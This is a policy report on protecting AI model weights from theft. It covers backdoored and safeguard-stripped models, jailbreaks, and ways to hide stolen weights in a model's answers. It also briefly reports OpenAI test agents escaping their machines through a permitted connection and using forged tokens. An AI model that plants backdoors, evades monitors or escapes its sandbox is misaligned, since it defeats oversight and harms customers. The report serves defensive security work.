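A thief can also alter a model and distribute it as the original. An on-premises buyer might get the altered file from an unofficial source, or a cut-price reseller might run it for users who never see the file. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes ways to slip an altered file into a model's usual distribution channels, such as taking over a publisher's account or intercepting a download. The damage depends on what the receiving system allows the model to do.

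Testing an altered model's behaviour may reveal little. In *Cleave*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered open models so that they stopped refusing cybersecurity requests but still refused up to 99 percent of other harmful ones. Existing checks detected none of these copies. The researchers' own check detected all of them and raised no false alarms on 44 public models, but it requires a trusted original to compare with the suspect file. For a closed model, only the developer and others who hold the weights have that original, so a buyer would need their help.

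Backdoors are just as hard to spot. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to plant one in an open Qwen model, which then leaked a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted another by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's weights. The same article reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly advise companies to check a file's cryptographic signature to confirm where it came from before they test how it behaves. A reseller's customer has no file to check, so they have to find out whether the developer authorised the reseller.

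All these experiments used open models, which are free to download, so an attacker doesn't need to steal a model to spread a backdoor. A stolen closed model would mainly help the attacker attract users, since people might take risks to get an expensive or restricted model cheaply. Customers who buy from the developer or an authorised platform should never encounter the altered copy, so this is probably the easiest of the harms for a careful buyer to avoid.

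### When the developer replaces the model

A developer that learns of a theft may want to replace the stolen model, so that attackers can no longer practise their attacks on a copy of the model its customers use. AISI lists the ability to withdraw a model as an advantage of keeping it closed. Customers would then have to retest their prompts and agents on the replacement and redo any fine-tuning, perhaps at short notice.

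Replacing a stolen model makes attacks less effective only if the new model differs enough from the original. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a lightly retrained version would remain open to many of the same jailbreaks. A developer might do better to keep the stolen model running, add filters against known attacks, and move customers over once a sufficiently different successor is ready.

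There is little evidence on how disruptive a sudden replacement would be. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini describe a related problem at their security company, Hacktron, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*. They worry that a model they depend on may fall under export controls, or that new hidden restrictions may stop it from doing some kinds of security work. They have also found that an older version sometimes performs better than its successor. They test open models partly to have an alternative. A customer that had already tested a fallback would also be in a much better position after a theft.

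### How much harm a theft adds

A theft may matter less because anyone can download a very good model for free. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, which advocates for open models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher whose figures appear in Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, puts most open models two to six months behind at release, with Kimi K3 at 95 days and Amazon's Ergo at 175. The largest estimate is from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. On these figures, stealing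 the best model gives a thief a head start of two to eight months.

People can also misuse closed models without stealing them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a jailbreak around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed it, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. *Illusory Safety* (2025) describes how researchers stripped the safeguards from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku through their developers' fine-tuning services. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues from similar results that restricting access to the weights doesn't fix the more fundamental weakness. This argument has some merit, but a provider can respond to misuse of its own service by fixing a jailbreak, shutting down a fine-tuned model or closing an account, and it can't do any of these to a stolen copy.

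The comparison with open models also covers only the harm from a thief who wants a capable assistant, for whom an open model is a good substitute. An open model is a poor substitute for attacking a particular vendor's customers, since attacks tuned on Qwen worked badly on GPT-5 and Claude. It is no use to someone who wants the records in a customer's fine-tuned model.

Even for misuse, the lag in the skills that matter most can be much larger than the average lag. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, just before Moonshot released its weights. Their results appear in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* and in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which also gives figures for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for cyber tasks before K3. In one test, ExploitBench, a model must turn flaws in the Chrome browser's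 V8 engine into working attacks. The other test simulates an attack on a company's network.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, service safeguards off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks where the model gained full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The testers switched off the US models' service safeguards to measure their full ability, and a thief would have the models in roughly that condition. K3 could also do harm, since it completed the whole network attack in one of ten tries and its own safeguards didn't stop it. The results are preliminary and rest on few tests, but the difference between K3 and the US models is large.

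A thief might also take a model that the public can't use. Raschka's comparison of open and closed models doesn't cover this case, because it includes only closed models already on general release. AISI counts Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from general release, and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber skill since it began testing in 2023. AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and it treats that lag as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models. A theft would shorten that time. Withholding a model may have only a limited benefit, though, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, behind safeguards, when it was only slightly less capable than Mythos.

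Distillation may not transfer offensive cyber skills well. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so those outputs would contain little of it, which could explain K3's low scores. This explanation fits the scores, but it is a guess that depends on the accusation being true. A distilled model is more useful to attackers looking for ways to attack the original model's customers. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that training one model on a second model's answers made jailbreaks written for the first work better on the second, even when those answers included no responses to harmful requests. Distillation can therefore expose customers to some of the same risk as weight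 theft, even if no weights are stolen.

Even if most amateurs lack the computing power to run a stolen frontier model, they can still use attacks that someone else developed on it. Tom's Hardware reports that K3 requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more accelerators. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the best open model overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Gradient search takes even more memory than ordinary use. Hofer and colleagues needed about 22 hours on one high-end chip to tune a single general-purpose injection for a model with only 4 billion weights, and a trillion-weight model would need many such chips. But the thief needs them only during the search. The finished injection is a short piece of text, and anyone who buys it can send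 it to the vendor's customers without having the model.

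## The controls every holder of a copy should maintain

A thief can take a model from whichever holder protects it worst, so a developer needs a way to compare its partners' security with its own. The best-known scale is RAND's set of five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) describes this work as a standard that many frontier AI labs now use, although RAND is assessing its own influence here.

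### RAND's five security levels

Each level corresponds to one of RAND's five classes of attacker, and a system at that level should probably stop them.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Login with more than a password, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security reviews, review of suppliers' security |
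| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central storage for weights, approval by more than one person, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption of weights in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

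The levels are cumulative, so a holder at SL3 also maintains everything in SL1 and SL2. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A host that meets only SL2 may have no good defence against an administrator who copies the weights to a drive. SL3 is therefore a sensible minimum for anyone who holds a valuable closed model.

Security layers are independent only if no single flaw or person can defeat more than one of them. If one administrator controls two firewalls, they count as a single layer against that administrator.

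The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed slightly on SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its 2026 report *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 facilities that use proven technology.

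*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, which leaves them exposed to better-resourced attackers. It also says their models may now be as capable at hacking as some of the most sophisticated groups. If so, SL3 would stop fewer criminal groups than RAND expected.

RAND didn't write the 2024 security levels as a compliance regime, so a vendor that says it is "at SL3" may have assessed itself. A buyer should ask who checked, when, and whether they looked at the systems that hold the weights.

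### SL3 as a list of 262 controls

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. They are more specific than the SL3 measures in RAND's 2024 study, many of which were described in only a few words, such as "insider threat program", and left a lot of room for interpretation. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST that federal agencies already use.

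The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The earlier study gives a similar number, since it listed 38 vectors and found eight of them probably out of reach for criminals, insiders and weaker attackers. RAND designed the controls so that an organisation can introduce them gradually over six to 12 months. A partner that starts with weak security therefore can't credibly promise SL3 by next month. The developer can let the partner query the model in the meantime and hand over the weights once the controls are in place.

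Building on an existing catalogue should save large suppliers some work. Cloud hosts that serve the US government already undergo audits based on SP 800-53, so they may have evidence for many of the controls. A manufacturer that wants to run a model in its own factory probably has much less. Even a good general audit may not show whether anyone tracks copies of a model, because auditors usually look at customer data as a whole.

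RAND's supply chain requirements are much stricter at SL3 than at SL2. At SL2, an organisation has to review the security of its vendors. A developer that collects and files questionnaires from its cloud hosts has done roughly what this requires. At SL3, the organisation's supply chain security has to be commensurate with its own, and RAND wants it to monitor and secure the whole chain, including the air conditioners. SP 800-53 is more specific about outside services. It calls for organisations to hold providers to their own security requirements and to keep checking that the providers comply.

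### What each core control prevents

A holder can guard only the copies it knows about, so it should keep a register of where each copy is, which version it is, who is responsible for it and when they should delete it. The register has to include backups, compressed versions and the copies that servers load to run the model, since a 4-bit version in a forgotten test folder may be all a thief needs. Staff will sometimes forget to register a copy, so the holder should also scan its storage for files that look like weights. RAND recommends keeping weights on servers and never on laptops or other local devices, and at SL3 it recommends central storage on machines used for nothing else.

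RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit. This protects the weights on a stolen drive or backup as long as the key is kept elsewhere. At SL2, all keys belong in a key management system, a separate service that releases them only to approved people or software. Encryption does not stop a person whose account is allowed to request the key.

RAND's experts disagreed most on a few points, including how many people should have such accounts. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a developer cuts access to the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggests easing the conflict by restricting what authorised people can do. At SL3, they reach the weights only through software that makes illegitimate copying harder. An engineer fixing a slow server can then restart the model and measure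 its speed without being able to open the weights file. The software should be simple and contain as little outside code as possible, because a flaw in it could expose the file.

Some people still have to move weights, for example to install a model in a new data centre. RAND includes approval by more than one person in SL3. Typically, the key management system releases a key only after two authorised people have separately confirmed the request, so one bribed administrator or stolen login is not enough to obtain it. A written rule is much weaker than a system that enforces the requirement, and neither approver should be able to change that system's settings alone. The second approver may stop reading requests if dozens arrive every day, so it makes sense to reserve this control for rare actions such as exporting or decrypting the weights.

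Hardware login keys protect against fake login pages. An attacker can use such a page to collect whatever the victim types, including a one-time code from a text message, and pass it on to the real site. A hardware key is a small device that uses a secret to answer a challenge from the website. Its answer works only for the genuine web address, so the attacker can't use an answer given to a fake page. RAND recommends these keys for sensitive actions from SL2 upwards.

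But much of the access in a data centre belongs to software, which can't press a button on a hardware key. Such keys would probably have done little against the exposed credentials and forged token that OpenAI's agents used at Hugging Face. Credentials for software should expire quickly and give access only to the systems it needs.

Separated networks limit how far an intruder can go. A holder can put the weights in a part of its network that staff laptops, email and customers' uploads can't reach directly, and route all traffic through a few monitored connections. The holder would also apply an egress limit at those connections. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test machines through a permitted connection, so a holder should treat every permitted connection as a possible way out.

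Vetting can reveal a false work history or a conflict of interest before someone gets access to weights, but it is a poor guide to what that person will do years later. RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and few private employers check their staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency does. RAND also points out that recruiters can pretend to be anyone. They might pose as transparency campaigners to approach an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive. Staff need to be able to recognize such an approach and have an easy way to report it.

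Monitoring has to catch the insiders whom vetting misses. At SL2, a holder logs every sensitive interaction with the weights. At SL3, it also searches automatically for unusual activity, has people review the logs, and sets up honeypots, which are decoys for intruders. A honeypot could be a fake weights file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. The logs should be on a separate system so that administrators can't edit the record of their own actions.

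An alert also has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. OpenAI's staff let their test continue after an early alert about the agents. RAND asks only at SL4 for a security team that other departments can't overrule. Holders at lower levels could also give their security team this authority, which costs much less than new hardware.

Attack tests by outside teams show whether the controls work together. For SL3, RAND calls for an elite, well-funded external team that can read the design and the code, acts as an insider, and focuses on the weights and the login system. It also calls for other testers to try to get into the building. At SL4, testers also try to extract the weights, both manually and automatically. Buyers should ask what a test covered, since a company can pass a test of its website and office network while its model servers remain vulnerable.

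When a partnership ends, the holder should delete its copies, and the developer needs some way to verify the deletion. Hurel and colleagues include data destruction among their measures against model theft. Deleting the file from one server may leave backups elsewhere. If the holder has only ever stored encrypted copies and the developer controls the key, the developer can make them all unreadable at once by destroying the key, and can confirm from its own records that the key was destroyed. Neither those records nor any inspection can prove that nobody saved a decrypted copy earlier.

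There is little evidence about which of these controls prevents the most thefts. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong on the list than about which ones matter most. They overwhelmingly agreed that two are important: well-built basic infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control its systems, and confidential computing, which protects weights while the model runs. RAND also warns that spending more on defending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. For example, weights in an unlocked server room are easy to steal even if the holder's network security is excellent.

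### What developers promise, and for whose machines

Leading developers publish security commitments for their most capable models. A customer needs to know whether these commitments cover the cloud hosts that run the models as well as the developer's own systems.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protection, including the ASL-3 Security Standard, for models that reach certain capability thresholds. This standard is Anthropic's own and is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 was the first model the company released under ASL-3, in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the standard proved feasible overall and that the company has been improving it since.

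In the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic promised strong protection against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and its own employees, among others. It did not promise this protection against state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or against about ten non-state groups with similar abilities. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The policy required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment would still meet the criteria.

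In November 2025, Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude in ordinary data centres, and two of them compete directly with Anthropic. With approval from a senior executive at one of these companies, an espionage team could get physical access to the servers and, in Habryka's view, extract the weights without much difficulty. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for those at the companies hosting Claude.

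Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss particular partners. When Habryka asked whether the protections covered an attack with executive backing, Clinton pointed to the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also thought such an attack was out of scope. He said his main concern for models at that level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

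The remaining disagreement was about who counts as an insider. Habryka thought most readers would take the word to mean Anthropic's staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom had the relevant access. He estimated the number at 2,000 to 3,000 if the word also covered everyone at the hosts who could reach the machines. Karnofsky replied that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that Anthropic's staff would outnumber outsiders in that group. He didn't know why the policy referred to access to *systems that process* the weights, and said he would push for a clearer version.

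One commenter and Habryka disagreed about whether a host's staff could take the weights. The commenter pointed to AWS's Nitro System, which AWS designed so that none of its employees can access customer data. The security company NCC Group had reviewed that claim and found no gaps. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. He added that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to do to resist physical attacks, and that many of those measures weren't yet standard practice.

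Habryka's reading fits the policy's wording better, since the policy named "internal employees" as a group and treated partners' environments separately. His scenario is unlikely, though. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year at about 6 percent, and a company that got caught could face criminal charges. The definition also matters for more ordinary thefts. A criminal who steals a host administrator's login gets the same access as the administrator, so a standard that doesn't cover the administrator may not cover the criminal either.

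OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, models with "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking need adequate safeguards, including security controls, before release. Models with "Critical" capability also need them during development. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale, recommending about SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks and about SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

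These frameworks are the developers' own policies, so they don't bind a cloud host or an on-premises customer unless the developer passes the requirements on. A buyer should ask each developer whether its standard applies at partners' sites and whether a partner's administrators count as insiders. The answer should name job roles, because a general assurance may settle little, as Anthropic's dispute shows.

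### Access without a copy

Many evaluators and researchers who need to study a model don't need a copy of its weights. In May 2026, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, Hurel and colleagues at RUSI set out how to give them access without one. Google, which develops models that evaluators test, helped pay for the project.

Their paper uses three levels of access. At AL1, or black-box access, the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers. At AL2, or grey-box access, the evaluator also sees part of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and may be able to fine-tune the model. At AL3, or white-box access, the evaluator can examine the weights, the internal activity they produce, the training data and the developer's detailed documentation. Even AL3 doesn't require handing over a copy, because the evaluator can have that access on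 the developer's own machines.

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access contributes to different security risks. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. The ratings for the risks closest to a leak are:

| Type of access | Access levels | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that continues too long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
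| Questions and answers | AL1–AL2 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | AL2–AL3 | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | AL2–AL3 | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings and system prompts | AL1–AL2 | Not rated | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | AL2–AL3 | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Evaluation data and results | AL1–AL2 | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
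| Connected tools and software | AL1–AL2 | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Computing infrastructure | AL2–AL3 | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Their definition of model theft includes distillation, so they give a medium rating to access that only lets someone ask the model questions. Across all the risks they considered, they rated permission to change the model's internals as the most dangerous type of access, because an attacker could plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. They describe the ratings as indicative and expect to revise them.

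The matrix is less helpful for deciding how to provide access. It gives a single rating for reading internals, although an evaluator who can read all the weights can perhaps copy the model, while one who sees only a few selected measurements can't. It also doesn't distinguish work on the developer's machines from work on the evaluator's.

To guard against model theft, Hurel and colleagues suggest environments from which users can't export files, and trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor. An evaluator could submit its analysis program to run beside the model and receive the results after a check that they contain no weights. The developer limits access to what the evaluation needs, and both sides log and review sessions and screen the people involved. To deal with stolen logins, the paper recommends hardware keys and monitoring for unusual activity.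 Credentials should expire automatically when the work is due to end, and a checklist should include confirming that the evaluator's accounts are closed.

Hurel and colleagues assign all the technical controls to the developer and have the developer and evaluator share most of the others. This seems right when the evaluator works on the developer's machines, where it can't install its own protections. But an evaluator that holds a copy of the weights needs the same controls as any other holder.

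Evaluators have good reasons to want more than AL1. They can ask only a limited number of questions, and their choices may reflect their own assumptions. Casper and colleagues, whom the RUSI paper cites, argue that testers who see only inputs and outputs may also misjudge the cause of a model's behaviour. A model might refuse a dangerous request because it lacks the knowledge or because it was trained to refuse, and the answer alone may not show which. The difference matters a great deal if a thief can remove the refusals.

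The objection to strict controls is that a developer can use them to avoid scrutiny. Hurel and colleagues report that some major companies give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models, and they cite a UK government finding that evaluators struggle to get the information they need. One of their main recommendations is that security concerns shouldn't impede safety-critical evaluation. Having evaluators work on the developer's machines doesn't fully solve the problem, because the developer can watch the tests and might learn to prepare its next model for them.

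This objection is convincing when a developer refuses deep access altogether. It is a weaker argument for giving evaluators copies, since they can learn most of what they want without having the file. The developer could agree to open the session logs only after a suspected breach, or let an independent party hold them. Either arrangement would protect the evaluator's methods without adding another copy of the weights.

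### Minimum controls for each type of partner

The table below combines controls mostly from RAND and from Hurel and colleagues, though neither source assigns them to partners in this way. The table assumes the model is a valuable closed model or a private fine-tuned version of an open one.

These controls are hardest for on-premises customers to maintain. A cloud host can spread the cost of SL3 over thousands of clients, while a mid-sized manufacturer would have to build an insider threat programme and hire expert testers to protect one model. If it can't, the developer should offer it a hosted service or a copy that its staff can't read. Partners without a copy need fewer controls, but their accounts can still help an intruder, as Mercor's role in the Mythos incident suggests.

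| Partner | Level to aim for | Minimum controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud host | SL3 | Register of copies; encryption with separately held keys; two-person approval for exports; separate networks; monitoring of its own administrators; outside tests aimed at the weights; verified deletion |
| Inference platform | SL3 | Everything required of a cloud host, plus strong isolation between the weights and any code that customers upload |
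| On-premises customer | SL3, or no readable copy | One registered copy on dedicated machines; a short list of named administrators; no route for staff to copy the file; two-person approval; vetting; logs the developer can inspect; verified deletion |
| Evaluator with a copy | SL3 | The same controls as an on-premises customer, plus a fixed end date and a check of all network connections before each test |
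| Evaluator without a copy | SL2 for its own systems | Work on the developer's machines with no file export; named accounts with hardware keys; access limited to the agreed tests; session logs; automatic expiry |
| Data contractor | SL2 | Accounts that open only the models needed for the work; hardware keys; vetting for staff with internal access; prompt removal of accounts when staff leave |
| Chip or server supplier | Depends on the holder's level | Signed firmware; prompt security fixes; no remote maintenance without the holder's approval and supervision |
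| Reseller | SL1, or SL3 if it hosts the model | Secure storage and regular replacement of access keys; no hosting without the developer's consent |
| Customer that only sends queries | SL1 | Login with more than a password; access keys kept out of published code; quick cancellation of exposed keys |

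## Slowing, detecting and tracing the copying of weights

An intruder who can read a model's weights still has to get the file out. The file is so large that limiting outgoing data can make this take months or years, which gives the holder's staff time to notice. If the theft succeeds anyway, a mark hidden in the file may let the developer identify whose copy leaked.

### Size as a defence

The time needed to copy a model over a network is

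T = N × b / (c × r)

Here T is the number of days, N is the number of weights and b is the bytes each one takes up. The thief can compress the file by a factor c before sending it, and r is the number of bytes that can leave each day without anyone noticing. A model with 1 trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 TB, so the formula gives:

| Data that can leave unnoticed | No compression | Eightfold compression |
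| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 GB a day | 100 days | 12.5 days |
| 1 GB a day | 1,000 days | 125 days |

The holder can't do much about N or b, but it can cap r with an egress limit. The limit has to cover all exits combined. If a host allows each of 1,000 servers to send 1 GB a day, a thief who controls them all can take the whole terabyte in one day.

Slowing a theft only helps if someone is looking for the intruder. If the holder of the weights has a 1 percent chance of discovering an intruder on any given day, a thief who needs 12.5 days to copy them succeeds 88 percent of the time, one who needs 100 days succeeds 37 percent of the time, and one who needs 1,000 days almost never succeeds. If the daily chance is only 0.1 percent, even the 1,000-day theft succeeds 37 percent of the time.

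A slow theft is also worth less to someone who just wants a capable model, because free models may be just as good by the time the copying finishes.

Egress limits do little to protect small models like Miqu, which a thief could copy out in under four days without exceeding a limit of 10 GB a day. They also don't stop somebody from carrying a drive with the weights on it out of the building.

### How small a thief can make the file

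The compression factor is the most uncertain part of the formula. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work well immediately. A thief can accept a model that compression has badly degraded and repair it later with some more training.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed two small open models, retrained them briefly, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

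| Model | Original score (16 bits per weight) | Light compression | Medium compression | Heavy compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 56.5 | 55.5 (2.03 bits) | 54.9 (1.15 bits) | 48.4 (0.58 bits) |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.5 | 65.5 (3.01 bits) | 61.2 (2.26 bits) | 48.5 (about 1.5 bits) |

The smaller model shrank about 14-fold, to 1.15 bits per weight, and lost only 1.6 points. The larger one lost much more, possibly because it got only a twentieth as much retraining. The paper's most striking figure is a 160-fold compression of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, but Brown and colleagues measured only how much the weights had changed and didn't test whether the compressed model still worked.

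The abstract claims 16-fold to 100-fold compression with minimal trade-offs. The tests of working models support roughly the bottom of that range, and only for the smaller model. The tests also start from 16 bits per weight, and a model that already runs at 4 bits can't be compressed as much further. Going from one byte per weight to 1.15 bits is a sevenfold reduction, so the eightfold compression in the example above is a sensible planning assumption. A cautious holder might assume greater compression, because the paper has some evidence that larger models are easier to compress.

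The same paper tests two ways of changing the weights to hinder theft. One is extra training that makes them harder to compress, but only by 3 to 10 percent. In the example above, that would turn 12.5 days into less than 14. The other is to keep rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker can undo the rearrangement mathematically, and the paper concludes that this defence isn't enough alone. Limiting r looks like a much better use of a holder's effort.

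### Why a busy host is harder to cap

A site that only stores weights rarely has to send data out, so it can set a very low limit on outgoing data and move the occasional new copy on encrypted drives. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's security levels, requires such drives for any transfer above the limit. It also calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an intruder controls the software undetected. According to the draft, the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

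A host with many users often doesn't meet that condition. If it sends 1 TB of answers a day, its daily limit on outgoing data has to be at least 1 TB, which would let a thief take a 1 TB model in a day. The thief's main obstacle is making the stolen data look like ordinary answers.

Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take. In their scenario, the intruder controls the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't carry out a drive. The host checks that all outgoing traffic has the right format. So the intruder hides pieces of the weights in answers to as many as 200,000 accounts under their control, using up to a tenth of the data in each answer. For a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, these assumptions give the following times:

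| What each account receives | Hidden data per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 31 GB | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 607 GB | 6 days | 4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 23 TB | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The last column is close to a worst case. It assumes slightly more compression than the heaviest in the tests, which already did visible damage. The estimate also assumes a fixed 0.1 percent daily chance of detection, however much the thief sends. On that assumption, compression raises the chance of stealing the model through text alone from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent. But 200,000 accounts all behaving oddly would probably attract attention sooner.

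The table suggests a useful precaution. A host can run the valuable language model on machines that send out only text, and use separate machines to turn that text into speech or pictures. It can then base the language model's limit on outgoing data on its text traffic, which is far smaller than speech or picture traffic.

Hosts can also compress legitimate traffic. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used small language models to compress real chat text to about a tenth of its size. A host that sends 1 TB of answers a day could then lower its daily limit to about 100 GB, so a theft that took one day would take ten. A machine outside the protected network would expand the text before it reached the user. Both machines must calculate exactly the same probabilities, however, because tiny numerical differences can garble the text.

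The same paper tests a more drastic restriction, in which the protected model only answers yes-or-no questions from a weaker model outside. On easier tests, ten answers let the weaker model solve 23 to 72 percent of the problems that only the protected model had solved before. On harder tests, the range was 7 to 38 percent. The weaker model did nearly as well on the easier tests when it answered its own questions. This is an interesting research idea, but buyers can't reasonably demand it yet.

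Leading developers have started to use egress limits. Anthropic introduced "preliminary" ones in 2025 and described them as more experimental than its other new controls. It expected them to become tight enough that a thief would find it very difficult to copy a model before being detected. Because of the limits, the company had already had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the limit, so a buyer should ask how many days it would take to transfer a compressed copy of the weights out of the vendor's systems.

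Among the strictest controls are RAND's designs for data centres with links that physically carry data in only one direction. These data centres have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response. Most commercial hosts will need controls that work with ordinary traffic.

### Checking answers against the model

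One option is to check whether the model produced each outgoing answer. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) using the probabilities it calculates and random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same answer. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, so it no longer matches the result of the repeated calculation.

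*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system that checks a model's answers for hidden data, such as stolen weights. The host logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate server runs a random sample of the log through a trusted copy of the model and scores how plausible each token is. Even without tampering, the answers don't match perfectly, because computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, about 2 percent of tokens could have come out differently for this reason. An intruder who wants to avoid detection has to hide data in this small natural variation.

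The tests used 500 prompts from real conversations and four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what the answers could otherwise carry, which would slow a thief down by a factor of more than 200. In the paper's example, stealing a 1 TB model from a busy host would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The limit on hidden data is an upper bound calculated from which tokens the check would accept. It was not tested in a staged theft, and a real thief would probably get less data out.

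The false alarm rate is less clear, because the body of the paper gives 0.01 percent while the abstract's figure reads as 1 percent. If the rate is the share of honest tokens flagged, and errors are independent, about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain a false alarm at the lower rate, and more than 99 percent at the higher one. Either way, staff shouldn't react to a single flagged token. Rinberg and colleagues suggest combining the scores by user or by machine, and leave the method to each security team.

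Checking answers takes much less computation than producing them. The checking server can process a whole answer in one pass, and typically uses its hardware three to five times as efficiently as a server that writes token by token. It also needs to check only a random sample of messages. If 1 percent of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. However, the checking server needs its own copy of the weights, which the holder has to protect like any other copy.

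The protection depends on five assumptions:

- the checking server is honest
- the logs are complete and nobody has altered them
- the intruder can't predict which answers the server will check
- the checking server doesn't itself leak the weights
- the intruder can't choose or influence the random numbers

The second and third are hard to meet when the intruder may be one of the host's own administrators. The developer could run the checking server itself and choose the sample, but it would still need some assurance that the host logs every outgoing answer.

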